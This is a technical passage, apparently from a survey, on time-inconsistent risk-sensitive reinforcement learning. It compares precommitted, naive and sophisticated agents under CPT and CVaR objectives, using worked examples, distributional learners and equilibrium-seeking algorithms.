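The theorem covers every score that depends only on the distribution of returns, including the CPT value and CVaR. It assumes that the state and action determine the reward, but a developer can rewrite a task with random rewards by moving the randomness into the next state. The theorem concerns the information a policy needs to get the best score, as judged from the start. It does not imply that the agent would still rank the same plan first at a later evaluation point.

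Lepel and Barakat also ran a small experiment to show that observing the total reward so far can help. The first step paid +1 or −1 with equal probability. The policy then chose between a sure 1, a sure 0, and an even chance of 0 or 3. Over 20 runs, the policy that observed the total did better than the one that did not when the utility was neither linear nor exponential. With an exponential utility, it had no advantage. This is consistent with their counterexample, which proves a gap for some problems but not all.

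The total so far could matter in this task. With Tversky and Kahneman's utility and no probability weighting, the gamble is better after +1 (expected utility 2.19 against 1.84), but the sure 1 is better after −1 (0 against −0.20).

In most of their other experiments, Lepel and Barakat used networks without explicit memory, sometimes adding a few past states to the input. They report that this worked well in their simple tasks. Since such a network can fall short of the best plan without any sign of it in training, comparing it with a reward-aware policy seems worthwhile whenever rewards arrive before the last step.

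### What the total does not record

In the running example, the total is zero at B, and an agent that observes it and replans there still prefers the sure 100 to the gamble. The total does not indicate that the agent had only a 10% chance of reaching B.

Suppose the agent did remember this number. At B it could then replace w by the adjusted curve

$$\tilde w(q)=\frac{w(0.1\,q)}{w(0.1)}$$

which treats a chance q at B as the chance 0.1q that it was at A. (Dividing by w(0.1) only rescales the scores.) The gamble is now worth 180 × w(0.05)/w(0.1), or about 127, against 100 for the sure prize. The agent gambles, as the plan requires.

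In general, one number is not enough. If the 90% of episodes that miss B end with 120 instead of nothing, the best plan from A changes to taking the 100, even though the prizes and odds at B, the total of zero there and the 10% chance of reaching it are all the same as before.

| Plan at B | Value from A if missing B pays 0 | Value from A if missing B pays 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 23.7 | 103.1 |
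| Take the 100 | 18.6 | 114.2 |

With a consolation prize of 120, a return of 0 is a rare bad outcome, and w gives it too much weight. Whether the gamble is worth planning thus depends on what would have happened elsewhere. For tasks with gains only, the value from A of an option at B is

$$\int_0^\infty w\big(p\,P_B(u^+>z)+S(z)\big)\,dz$$

where p is the chance of reaching B, P_B refers to the outcomes of the option, and S(z) is the probability that an episode misses B and ends with a utility above z. To reproduce the plan, an agent that replans would need p and the whole function S, which covers all the episodes that did not happen. A frozen policy needs neither, because training has already built their effect into its action probabilities.

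### A threshold for CVaR

CVaR is also inconsistent over time, but the remedy requires much less information. Suppose the score is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. Nine episodes in ten end with a gain of 20, and the tenth leads to a state C, where the agent can either accept a sure loss of 60 or take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing.

From the start, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach C, so accepting the loss scores −60 and gambling scores −50. The best plan is therefore to gamble. At C, an agent that averages the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible scores the sure loss at −60 and the gamble at −100, so it drops the plan and accepts the loss.

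Bäuerle and Ott found the remedy in 2011, and Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, restate it with a proof. It rests on a way of writing CVaR for the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)=\max_b\Big\{\,b-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-R,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best b is a return that separates the worst fraction of returns from the rest. Once b is fixed, only the average shortfall below b still depends on the policy. This is an expected utility, so it is consistent over time as long as the agent knows its running total. In the example, any b between 0 and 20 works. With b = 0, the sure loss at C has a shortfall of 60, while the gamble's average shortfall is 50, so an agent that keeps this threshold gambles as planned.

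One can also describe the correction as an adjusted risk level. The worst tenth of all episodes consists of exactly the episodes that reach C. The agent should therefore use a risk level of 100% at C, averaging over all outcomes, and 0% in the other branch. Weighted by the chance of each branch, these levels average to the original 10%. An agent that adjusts its risk level this way keeps the plan, whereas one that applies 10% afresh at C does not.

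Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that whether a plan counts as time-consistent depends on which risk measure the agent applies later. The obvious choice is a measure that gives the original score when applied stage by stage. They cite results showing that, within a broad class of well-behaved measures that includes CVaR, such a measure exists only for the average and the worst case.

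They also work in the other direction, starting from a policy and constructing later measures that make it consistent. This is possible if no alternative is uniformly better, and they do it by considering only events where the policy does no worse than the alternatives. Because the construction starts from the policy, it can justify a great many policies, so calling a policy "time-consistent" means little without specifying the later measure. The adjusted risk level is less arbitrary, since it follows from the original score. The construction also assumes that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score, which is not true of the CPT value when losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.

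### A frozen utility for the CPT value

The credit φ(R) from the policy gradient theorem looks like a natural counterpart of the threshold. It assigns a number to every return and depends on the policy only through the distribution of returns. A developer could record φ when training ends and let the agent replan with φ as an ordinary utility function. The agent's later choices would then be consistent with one another, but they might not match the plan.

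A plan that is best when judged from the start is also among the best under its own φ, as long as w has a finite slope at the probabilities involved. If another plan were better under that φ, a small shift towards it would raise the CPT value.

In the running example, however, this guarantee is weak. For the agent that always enters and has settled on gambling at B about 80% of the time, φ assigns about 122 to a return of 100 and about 244 to a return of 180. The sure prize and the even gamble at B are then both worth about 122, so the agent is indifferent. It may keep its mixture, or it may take the 100 every time, which lowers the value from A from 23.8 to 18.6, the naive agent's score. Freezing φ at the deterministic plan "always gamble" is worse, because the 100 then gets more credit than the gamble and the agent would switch.

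Ties of this kind are harmless for CVaR. The formula above takes a maximum over b, so any policy that ties with the plan at the best threshold has a CVaR at least as high as the plan's. If the score instead favours the best outcomes, as w does for rare gains, a tied policy scores no higher than the plan and may score lower.

Ávila Pires and colleagues study such a score, the average over the best fraction of returns, and show that it too reduces to an expected utility with a threshold, but the best threshold now minimises the formula instead of maximising it. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 1.5 or nothing, and the score is the average over the best tenth. Always gambling scores 1.5 and never gambling scores 1. The correct threshold is 1.5, and the utility is the amount by which the return exceeds it. Neither option can return more than 1.5, so an agent that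 keeps this threshold is indifferent between the best policy and the worst.

When a plan mixes actions, a frozen φ gives the agent the values but not the probabilities of choosing each action. The agent has to store those probabilities too, and once it has them it has little need to replan.

### What dynamic programming can optimise with a total

Dynamic programming solves a task backwards, choosing the best action at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on. The version that Ávila Pires and colleagues analyse keeps the full distribution of the remaining return for every state, while standard methods keep only the average. It also adds to the state a number called the stock, which is a starting value plus the reward so far. If later rewards count less, the method rescales the stock at each step. For every pair of state and stock, it picks the action for which the stock plus the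 remaining return has the best score.

The developer chooses the starting stock. With one reward per apple and a score that penalises any final distance from zero, an optimal agent collects three apples if its stock starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. For CVaR, the developer sets the starting stock to minus the threshold and scores the shortfall below zero, so the stock combines the total and the threshold. The developer can find the threshold by trying a grid of starting stocks. Ávila Pires and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the developer has to choose the search range case by case.

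This method makes each choice as a sophisticated agent does, taking later choices as given. It is guaranteed to find the plan that is best as judged from the start only if the score meets conditions that Ávila Pires and colleagues identify. The main one is indifference to mixtures, which means that if one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it still does so when chance picks the starting point. The second is indifference to discounting, which means that shrinking all returns by the same factor never reverses a ranking. In tasks of limited length, these two conditions are sufficient, and if either fails, there are tasks in which the method misses the best plan. For endless tasks with discounting, the proofs also require bounded sensitivity, meaning that the score changes at most in proportion to the change in the distribution.

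The CPT value fails the main condition, as the running example shows. From B, the sure 100 scores 100 and the gamble scores 75.7. From the state where the episode ends with nothing, the two plans tie. But when chance picks B with probability 0.1 and the other state otherwise, the gamble scores higher, at 23.7 against 18.6 for the sure 100.

| Score, with a reference point of zero | Indifferent to mixtures | Indifferent to discounting | Bounded sensitivity |
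|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | yes | yes | yes |
| Utility with exponent 0.88 and loss factor 2.25, no weighting | yes | yes | no |
| Shortfall below a fixed threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| CPT value with linear utility and γ = 0.61 | no | yes | no |

The second row is the score in the two-step betting task, so the method finds the best plan there. With the CPT value in the running example, the method takes the sure 20 at A, as the sophisticated agent does, and no amount of extra computation would make it act like the precommitted agent.

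Smoothing the ends of the weighting function, as the convergence proofs for policy gradients require, does not help either. With linear utility, the smoothed curve gives the CPT value bounded sensitivity. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that every score with bounded sensitivity that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. The smoothed CPT value still distorts probabilities, so it is not an expected utility and cannot be indifferent to mixtures. In tasks of limited length, the method can handle slightly more scores, such as a score of 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, which is not an expected utility.

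## Hand-worked cases of scoring risk afresh at every state

In each state, many risk-sensitive learners apply the distortion only to the returns still possible from there and take the action with the best score, without carrying a threshold or storing a plan. Judging the situation afresh at every step does not by itself make these agents naive, because the label also depends on how they work out which returns are still possible.

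### Replanning and bootstrapping

A replanner scores every complete plan from the current state by the distribution of returns it would produce, then takes the first step of the best one. In the next state it discards that plan and scores the plans available from there.

A distributional learner stores an estimate of the distribution of remaining returns for each state and action. After each step, it updates the estimate by bootstrapping, combining the reward with the distribution stored for the action it would choose in the next state. The estimate therefore describes the returns the agent will get if it keeps choosing as it does.

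In the running example, the replanner is the naive agent. It enters at A to follow the plan worth 23.7, but at B it takes the 100 and so carries out the plan worth 18.6.

The distributional learner stores two distributions for B, a certain 100 and an even chance of 180. The certain 100 scores higher, so the learner uses it to update its estimate for entering at A. That estimate includes a 10% chance of 100 and leaves out the 180. Entering scores 18.6, so the learner takes the 20.

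Both agents would make the same choice at B for the same reason, but their calculations at A assume different things about B. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) shows the same pattern in problems where an agent decides when to stop, and defines the two types step by step. The naive and sophisticated agents agree at the last decision, which is a one-period problem. At every earlier decision, the sophisticated agent has the extra constraint that its plan may include only later choices it will really make.

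The learner passes the distribution of returns back from B to A and applies w only to compare actions. A third design, nested valuation, passes back the score and distorts it again at every step. This makes the design time-consistent, but it then optimises a different quantity, which *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes as typically hard to interpret.

### A prospect-theory curve in a quantile network

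The best-known learner of the second kind comes from Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their network receives a state x and a level τ between 0 and 1. For each action a it outputs Z_τ(x, a), the return that a fraction τ of episodes stays below. The agent scores an action by

$$Q_\beta(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[Z_{\beta(\tau)}(x,a)\big]$$

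with τ spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β a curve that distorts the levels. For CVaR over the worst tenth, β(τ) = 0.1τ, so the average covers only the lowest tenth of returns. Leaving out discounting, each update shrinks the difference

$$\delta=r+Z_{\tau'}\big(x',\pi_\beta(x')\big)-Z_\tau(x,a)$$

where r is the reward, x′ the next state and π_β(x′) the action with the highest distorted score there. The agent uses the same rule π_β for acting. The levels τ and τ′ in the update are undistorted, so the network learns the true distribution of returns under its own distorted choices.

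Dabney and colleagues tried the Tversky-Kahneman weighting curve with parameter 0.71, among others. They used only the weighting, without a reference point or loss aversion. On six Atari games, the resulting agent scored almost the same as the standard one.

This experiment is weak evidence about prospect theory, because the algorithm applies the curve to the sampled levels, not to the probabilities. A level of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and a level of 0.05 becomes 0.11, so the samples move towards the middle. The best 5% of returns then get about 1% of the weight. The CPT value with the same curve would give them more than 10%. Dabney and colleagues themselves remark that this setting reduces the influence of the tails. (They also write the score in a second form, which would enlarge the tails here. But that form gives the wrong answer for CVaR, so it is presumably a slip.)

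Under this rule, the running example has no conflict. "Enter, then gamble" scores 1.9 from A and "enter, then take the 100" scores 3.0, while at B the gamble scores 79. All three types take the 20. The Atari comparison also used average scores, which cannot show whether an agent has abandoned an earlier plan. Dabney and colleagues listed the convergence of training with such distortions as an open question.

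### Two gambles in a row

Zhou and colleagues designed a problem to show how this kind of update can go wrong. The agent chooses twice between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. The score is CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes.

| First choice | Second choice | Possible returns | CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| gamble | gamble | 200 (81%), 90 (18%), −20 (1%) | 79 |
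| gamble | sure loss | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| sure loss | gamble | 95 (90%), −15 (10%) | −15 |
| sure loss | sure loss | −10 | −10 |

For two gambles, the worst tenth of episodes consists of the 1% that end at −20 and another 9% that end at 90, with an average of 79. The published table gives 7.9, evidently a misplaced decimal point, and lists the probability of the 95 return as 0.81 instead of 0.9. Neither error affects the ranking.

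At the second choice, the worst tenth of a single gamble's outcomes are all losses of 10, so the sure loss of 5 scores better. The distributional learner takes this into account at the first choice, where gambling scores −15 and the sure loss −10. It accepts both sure losses and passes up two gambles with an average payoff of 89 each. The replanner starts with the plan that has a CVaR of 79, gambles once, then switches to the sure loss and ends with a CVaR of −15.

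A small change to the score can remove the conflict. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) uses the same kind of update but scores actions by a mixture of the average return and a tail measure such as CVaR. In the two-gamble problem, once the average makes up more than about 5% of this mixture, the gamble scores better at the second choice too, and every type of agent gambles twice.

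Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent has to look back as well as ahead. Their algorithm, Trajectory Q-Learning, scores the return of the whole episode given the history so far. They define the history as states and actions, without rewards, and most of their analysis assumes that each action leads to a known next state. After the first gamble, the agent's history doesn't include whether it won, so it scores both gambles together, 79 against −15, and gambles again.

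If the history did include the first reward, the agent would drop the plan. After a win, the sure loss would score 95 and a second gamble 90; after a loss, they would score −15 and −20. This remedy works here because the agent's score otherwise leaves out the first reward, which the agent could have observed. By the same definitions, it wouldn't help in the running example, where arriving at B reveals that the 10% chance came up. The agent has received no reward by then, so the whole-episode return given the history is just the return from B, and the 100 again scores higher.

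### Neither of two optima

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, examined the same update for CVaR and proved that in general it reaches neither the best policy as judged from the start nor the best policy under nested valuation. Their proof consists of small examples with unspecified probabilities, which are easy to replace with numbers.

Suppose a coin toss either pays 1 and ends the episode or pays nothing and leads to a second state. There the agent can take a sure 0.01 or toss again for 1. The score is the average over the worst 40% of episodes. From the start, the plan to toss again leaves a 25% chance of getting nothing, so the worst 40% is that 25% plus another 15% that get 1. That plan scores 0.375, while the plan to take the sure payment scores 0.01. But when the agent scores its options afresh in the second state, the worst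 40% of outcomes from a single toss are all zeros, so it takes the 0.01.

The best plan here is to toss every time. This requires no memory, so a missing running total does not cause the failure. The replanner also takes the 0.01. Foresight would make no difference because the first state offers no choice.

The distributional learner and an agent using nested valuation choose differently in a variant where the sure 0.01 is offered before the first toss and there is no choice afterwards. The nested-valuation agent scores the tosses at 0 and takes the 0.01. The distributional learner scores them at 0.375 and tosses, which is also the best plan judged from the start.

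Lim and Malik's remedy uses the CVaR threshold, which is 1 in the first example. The agent subtracts each reward from the threshold as the reward arrives, and picks the action with the smallest average shortfall. In the second state, the toss has an average shortfall of 0.5 and the sure payment 0.99, so the agent tosses. Lim and Malik prove that this rule carries out the best plan if the stored distributions are correct, the best plan is unique, and that plan depends only on the current state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that the last condition makes this a special case. It is an open question whether learning always finds the right distributions.

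Their other example has three decisions, each with the same two actions. The bold action brings a reward with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and for the cautious one these figures are 0.8 and 0.4. The rewards follow normal distributions, and each counts 10% less than the one before. Lim and Malik report that from the start, always choosing the bold action is best if CVaR covers more than about the worst 62.5% of episodes. At the last decision, the bold action is best only above about 83%. (An exact calculation gives about 65% and 81%, which does not affect the argument.)

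At a level of 70%, which lies between the two, a plan fixed in advance to take three bold actions scores 1.93 from the start. The distributional learner finds the cautious action better at the last decision. Given that choice, the cautious action is also better at the second decision, and then at the first, so the learner scores 1.86. The replanner begins boldly, as the best plan requires, but turns cautious at the second decision and stays cautious, scoring 1.82.

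| Problem | Best plan | Replanner | Distributional learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, CPT value | 23.7 | 18.6 | 20 |
| Two gambles, CVaR at 10% | 79 | −15 | −10 |
| Coin tosses, CVaR at 40% | 0.375 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bold or cautious, CVaR at 70% | 1.93 | 1.82 | 1.86 |

All scores are calculated from the start of the episode, and the first column counts only deterministic plans. For the distributional learner, scoring afresh lowers the best plan's score by between about 4% (last row) and about 97% (coin tosses). In the two-gamble problem the drop is larger than the whole score, from 79 to −10.

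### Mistake or equilibrium

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of optimisation biased, and *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) repeats Lim and Malik's verdict that such methods are optimal for neither kind of objective. The literature following Strotz uses a different standard. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026), it is widely accepted to treat the decision as a game between the current self and all future selves, and to look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game.

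By that standard, the learner's answers in the table are correct. In the two gambles, the second self prefers −5 to −10, and the first self, knowing this, prefers −10 to −15, so neither gains by changing its own choice. Lim and Malik's proof does not rule out this reading, because they compared the learner with the best policy from the start and with the nested optimum, and an equilibrium need not be either.

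The equilibrium also requires a different proof technique. Proofs in ordinary reinforcement learning rely on the fact that a better choice in a later state never makes an earlier state worse. This fails in the running example, where switching from the gamble to the 100 at B raises the agent's score there but lowers its score from A. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) therefore works backwards from the last decision, settling later choices before earlier ones.

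Nobody disputes the arithmetic, so the disagreement is over what the developer was trying to achieve. Zhou and colleagues define an objective judged from the start, and a method that misses it by 89 points out of 79 has failed at that task. Théate and Ernst also begin with an objective of this kind, to maximise the average return while keeping the probability of a very low return under a limit, but they concede that their action rule is not exactly equivalent to it.

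If a developer wants an agent that stands by its choice in every state, the equilibrium is a reasonable target. The usual argument for it, that a person without a commitment device can do no better, is weaker for software, because a developer can easily train a policy on whole episodes and then freeze its parameters. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), which studies agents whose discounting makes them inconsistent, also questions whether an equilibrium policy is always the one to play. These doubts don't apply if the equilibrium is used only to describe what the learner does.

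### Where the equilibrium reading breaks down

The equilibrium reading has limits even as a description. It works best in tasks of limited length where each state has a single best action. The program can then solve the last decision first and work backwards, finishing after one sweep per decision. Zhou and colleagues show that the update is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not bring two different estimates closer together. This removes the standard guarantee of convergence, but in their two-gamble problem the estimates still settle after two sweeps, on the plan worth −10.

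If the sure prize at B were 75.7 instead of 100, the agent would be indifferent there between taking it and gambling. If it would gamble, entering is worth 23.7 from A, so it enters. If it would take the sure prize, entering is worth 14.1, so it takes the 20 at A instead. Both are equilibria. If the agent maximised average returns, its choice in a tie at B could never affect its choice at A. With prospect-theory returns, a small estimation error near a tie can reverse the agent's behaviour one step earlier.

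Tasks without a fixed end can have several equilibria even when no two actions tie. Suppose an agent can stop with 40 or carry on. Carrying on yields 100 with probability 0.05, ends with nothing with probability 0.05, and otherwise returns the agent to the same choice. The weighting parameter is 0.61, as before.

If the agent will stop next time, carrying on now leads to 100, 40 or nothing and is worth 40 × w(0.95) + 60 × w(0.05), or 39.6, so stopping is better. If the agent will always carry on, it eventually gets 100 or nothing with equal probability, which is worth 42.1, so carrying on is better. "Always stop" and "always carry on" are therefore both equilibria.

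Which equilibrium the learner reaches depends on its initial estimates. If it starts with an estimate of zero for carrying on, it stops, and its updates keep confirming that choice. If it starts with an estimate of 100, the score of carrying on falls towards 42.1 but never below 40, and the learner keeps carrying on. If the task has a last round, stopping is the only equilibrium, however many rounds there are.

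*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) reports a similar dependence on the starting policy in a stopping problem where the inconsistency comes from discounting. One equilibrium is the best from every starting state, but an agent that starts from the naive policy reaches a different one. So predicting what a sophisticated learner will do also requires knowing how its developer initialised it.

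With losses, the same task can have no deterministic equilibrium that ignores the time. Let the agent either settle for a loss of 40 or carry on, which costs 100 with probability 0.05, costs nothing with probability 0.05, and otherwise brings it back to the choice. Use the same curve for losses. If the agent will settle next time, carrying on scores −39.6, so it should carry on now. If it will always carry on, carrying on scores −42.1, so it should settle now. Either expectation defeats itself. (Loss aversion multiplies all the scores by the same number and changes nothing. With Tversky and Kahneman's own loss parameter of 0.69, the same thing happens at a sure loss of 44.)

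A learner that updates its estimate repeatedly does not converge here. Right after a sweep in which settling looked best, carrying on scores −39.6. Each further sweep adds another round of carrying on to the estimate and slightly lowers the score. On the sixth, the score is −40.1 and settling looks best again, which returns the estimate to where it began. The preferred action therefore changes twice every six sweeps for as long as training lasts.

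Two kinds of policy would be consistent over time here, but the usual learner can follow neither. An agent that settles with a fixed probability of about 15% would be indifferent between settling and continuing at every visit, but the learner always takes the action with the highest score. An agent that settles on every sixth round would never want to deviate, but a network that sees only the current state can't count rounds. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that an equilibrium exists under inconsistent discounting, as a limit of equilibria in tasks cut off after finitely many steps. The policies in that proof may depend on the full history, which such a network doesn't see.

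The rewards an agent collects along the way cause another difficulty. The learner of Dabney and colleagues scores only the return that remains. Ignoring past rewards doesn't change how CVaR ranks the options, because a past reward adds the same amount to each one. It does matter for CPT, which values returns relative to a reference point. In the two-step betting task, such a learner never bets, whereas a sophisticated agent with a fixed reference point bets after a loss. The learner may well be in equilibrium, but among selves that each reset the reference point, and its developer did not specify that preference.

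### Foresight can lower the score

In tasks with two decisions, a sophisticated agent never does worse than a naive one when judged from the start, because both make the same last choice and the sophisticated agent makes the best first choice given that last one. With three decisions, the sophisticated agent can do worse, although the table above might suggest otherwise.

Suppose winning the toss at B instead leads to a state C, where the agent can take 180 or an even chance of 400. At C, the 180 is better, since the gamble scores only 168. The sophisticated agent accounts for this at B, so it values the toss at 75.7, less than the 100, and at A it takes the 20 as before.

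The naive agent at B plans to toss and then go for the 400, which scores 116, so it tosses. If it wins, it takes the 180 instead. It had entered at A because of an even more ambitious plan, which scored 36.6. Its actual behaviour, "enter, toss, take the 180", scores 23.7 from A, compared with 20 for the sophisticated agent. It does better as scored from A because its wrong forecast at B kept it from taking the 100.

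Distributional learners can also behave naively if their developer trains them for the average return and applies the distortion only at deployment. In the problem with two gambles, the network's training assumes that it will gamble at the second choice, because the gamble has the higher average. It therefore scores gambling at 79 at the first choice, and gambles. At the second choice, the distortion makes the sure loss look better, so the network takes it and ends with −15, as the replanner does. Dabney and colleagues avoided this by using the distorted rule both for acting and for choosing the next action in the update. Whether a particular agent will behave naively can be predicted from the rule that picks that next action.

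## What happens when learning continues

A frozen policy keeps the type its training gave it. If a developer keeps updating the weights while the agent is in use, the type may change. The result depends on which choices the updates affect and on how the agent behaves at its other choices while the new data are collected.

### Continued training in the running example

In the running example, whole-episode training produces a policy that enters at A in about 85% of episodes and gambles at B about nine times in ten. Suppose this policy has separate parameters for A and B, so updating one choice does not change the other. The results below are derived from the CPT formula, not observed in a trained agent.

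If the developer keeps running complete episodes from A and scoring them with the same CPT value, the policy stays the same. It is already at a point where the gradient is zero, and the updates push it back whenever chance moves it away. An agent can therefore keep learning and stay precommitted, because no update scores the returns from B onwards separately.

Suppose the developer switches to episodes that start at B, perhaps to give the agent more practice in a state it rarely reaches. At B, the sure 100 beats a gamble worth 75.7, so training moves the policy to the 100. No episode passes through A, so the agent still enters there at the old rate, as a naive agent would, even though that rate made sense only for an agent that would gamble later.

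Finally, the developer retrains the choice at A on fresh episodes while holding the parameters for B fixed. Entering leads to the 100 one time in ten and is now worth 18.6, so the agent learns to take the sure 20, as the sophisticated agent does.

| Further training | Choice at A | Choice at B | CPT value from A | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes from A | enters 85% of the time | gambles 90% of the time | 24.5 | precommitted |
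| Then only episodes from B | enters 85% of the time | takes the 100 | 19.4 | naive |
| Then A alone, with B fixed | takes the 20 | would take the 100 | 20 | sophisticated |

The parameters at A of the program in the middle row are left over from when its parameters at B were different, and the program makes no false forecast.

The last row assumes that the program scores the two actions at A separately. If it pools all returns from A in one list, as Lepel and Barakat's objective does, and follows the gradient, the entry rate falls from 85% to about 68% and stops there. The policy is then worth 19.6. Taking the 20 every time would be better, but small gradient steps don't lead there because the value would first have to fall, to a low of 18.9 at an entry rate of about 12%.

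The result also depends on keeping the choice at B fixed. If the developer instead resumes whole-episode training of both choices while the agent still enters often, the agent gradually returns to gambling at B, because rare returns of 180 get a large credit, and the effect of fine-tuning on episodes from B disappears. An agent that has already learned to take the 20 and rarely enters is harder to bring back, because the updates push its very small entry rate back to zero. Whole-episode training can therefore restore the precommitted plan or preserve the sophisticated one, depending on when it resumes.

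A neural network usually computes its choices at A and B with shared weights, so fine-tuning at B may also shift the choice at A, in a direction that the CPT formula does not determine.

Starting episodes in the middle can change behaviour even without probability weighting. Suppose the developer of the two-step betting task fine-tunes the agent on episodes that begin just after the loss, with the running total reset to zero. The agent then unlearns the bet because the total no longer includes the loss. If the developer starts the total at −100 instead, betting still scores better and the agent keeps doing it. Starting from the actual total does not help in the running example, where the total at B is already zero.

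### A naive agent that observes itself

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* describes a procedure much like the retraining at A. A gambler plays for up to T periods, winning or losing one unit in each with equal probability. Before each period, the gambler may stop, continue, or toss a coin to decide.

The gambler starts with naive behaviour and observes how it plays out over a whole game. In each new round, the gambler again chooses an action in every situation, but assumes that all later actions will be those of the previous round. The rounds continue until the behaviour stops changing, and the gambler then behaves like the sophisticated agent.

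This takes at most T − 1 rounds of revision. The naive gambler already chooses correctly at the last decision. After one round, the decision before it is correct too, because the gambler now correctly forecasts the last one. Each further round corrects at least one earlier decision. The running example has two decisions and needs one round.

With three decisions, the intermediate stages can be surprising. In the longer version of the example, winning the toss at B leads to C, where the agent chooses between 180 and an even chance of 400. The procedure then runs as follows.

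| Stage | Choice at A | Choice at B | Choice at C | CPT value from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive behaviour | enters | tosses | takes the 180 | 23.7 |
| After one revision | enters | takes the 100 | takes the 180 | 18.6 |
| After two revisions | takes the 20 | takes the 100 | takes the 180 | 20 |

The first revision corrects the agent's choice at B, but at A the agent still relies on the toss it observed in the previous round, so it enters. Judged from A, the half-trained agent does worse than both the untrained and the fully trained agent. In the paper's five-period games, the CPT value rose as the gambler approached the sophisticated strategy, but this example shows that it does not always rise.

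The paper concludes that stronger probability distortion requires more rounds of training, but its two numerical cases do not establish a steady relation between the two. With a weighting parameter of 0.5, which distorts strongly, and a utility exponent of 0.9, the naive gambler needed two rounds. With a weighting parameter of 0.9 and a utility exponent of 0.5, one round was enough. Because both parameters changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distortion. The number of rounds also depends on the starting point. A gambler who may not randomise needs two rounds in the first case and none in the second, while one who begins by tossing a fair coin in every situation needs two in both.

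Behaviour can also swing back and forth before it settles, so observing a single round may reveal little about the final behaviour. The same paper applies the procedure to a chore with an immediate cost, where the inconsistency comes from giving extra weight to the present. Suppose a person has six days to do the chore and would most like to do it tomorrow, but prefers today to any day after that. The naive person puts it off until day 6. Having observed this, she does it on day 1. In the next round she waits, because she expects to do it the following day, and ends up doing it on day 4. Then she does it on day 1 again, and after the fourth revision she settles on day 2.

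The bound on the number of rounds relies on the task having a last decision. In the endless task where the agent can settle for a loss of 40, the naive agent always plans to settle a little later, so it starts by carrying on. Whichever choice the agent expects to make later, it prefers the opposite now, so the procedure reverses the choice in every round and never finishes.

### Revising a stopping rule in continuous time

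Huang and colleagues study a similar revision for an agent that watches a randomly moving price and can stop at any moment. Their payoff distorts probabilities but has no reference point, so it covers only part of prospect theory.

At each price, the agent compares stopping now with continuing until it next reaches a price where its current rule is to stop. It adopts the better option, keeping its old choice if they tie. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this step converges to an equilibrium from any starting rule if the state moves continuously along a line and mild technical conditions hold. Whether the same holds for more general processes is largely an open question.

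In this setting, the agent can add prices at which it stops but never remove them. The price moves so erratically that it returns to its starting point almost immediately, so if the rule is to stop at some price, continuing from there gives the same payoff as stopping. When the payoffs are equal, the agent keeps its old choice. This rules out the swings in the chore example, where waiting always takes at least a day.

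A single revision can still change the agent's behaviour drastically. Suppose the naive agent never stops, and the price eventually dwindles to zero. An agent that expects never to stop expects a payoff of zero, so it prefers to take any positive amount at once. After the revision, it therefore stops immediately at every price.

The rule "always stop immediately" is an equilibrium under any preferences in this setting, because continuing is pointless if the agent's later self would stop immediately. Other equilibria usually exist, and the starting rule determines which one the revisions reach. Continued learning of this kind makes the agent consistent, but does not necessarily lead it to the best consistent rule.

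### Algorithms that aim for the equilibrium

A developer can train an agent directly for an equilibrium policy instead of waiting for the agent to correct itself. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* does this with backward policy iteration, which scores each choice against something different from what the gambler's procedure uses.

The algorithm sweeps from the last decision to the first, scoring each action by assuming the later choices it has just revised. In the three-decision example, the first sweep chooses the 180 at C, then the 100 at B, then the 20 at A, and a second sweep changes nothing. The paper proves that two sweeps are always enough if the program can find the best action in every state. If each sweep instead uses the previous sweep's choices, convergence is guaranteed only after as many sweeps as there are decisions.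 The backward order also skips the stage in which the agent has corrected its choice at B but still enters at A.

If the program accepts any better action rather than the best one, training takes longer but still ends if there are finitely many states and actions. Each sweep that changes the policy raises the score at the latest decision it changes and leaves all later decisions as they were. The same policy therefore never recurs, and the final policy is an equilibrium. When actions vary continuously and the program searches only near the current one, the final policy is an equilibrium only in comparison with similar actions.

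The algorithm also needs a tie-breaking rule that keeps the old action unless another scores strictly higher. In the variant of the running example where the sure prize at B is 75.7, both options at B score the same. Without the rule, the choice at B could change in every sweep, and the choice at A would change with it. The rule makes training settle, but whether the agent then enters or takes the 20 depends on the initial policy.

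In this work, the score of a plan may depend on the time and state from which the agent judges it, and on a nonlinear function of the expected final state. This covers inconsistent discounting and penalties for variance, but not prospect theory, because it leaves out probability weighting. The algorithm cannot simply pass back the next state's score, because that score is judged from a different time and state. It keeps separate estimates of quantities such as the expected final state and uses them to correct the score. A distributional learner similarly separates estimation from scoring, so the same backward order should also work for CPT values in short tasks. The paper tests versions that learn from sampled episodes on a portfolio problem in which the investor weighs average wealth against variance.

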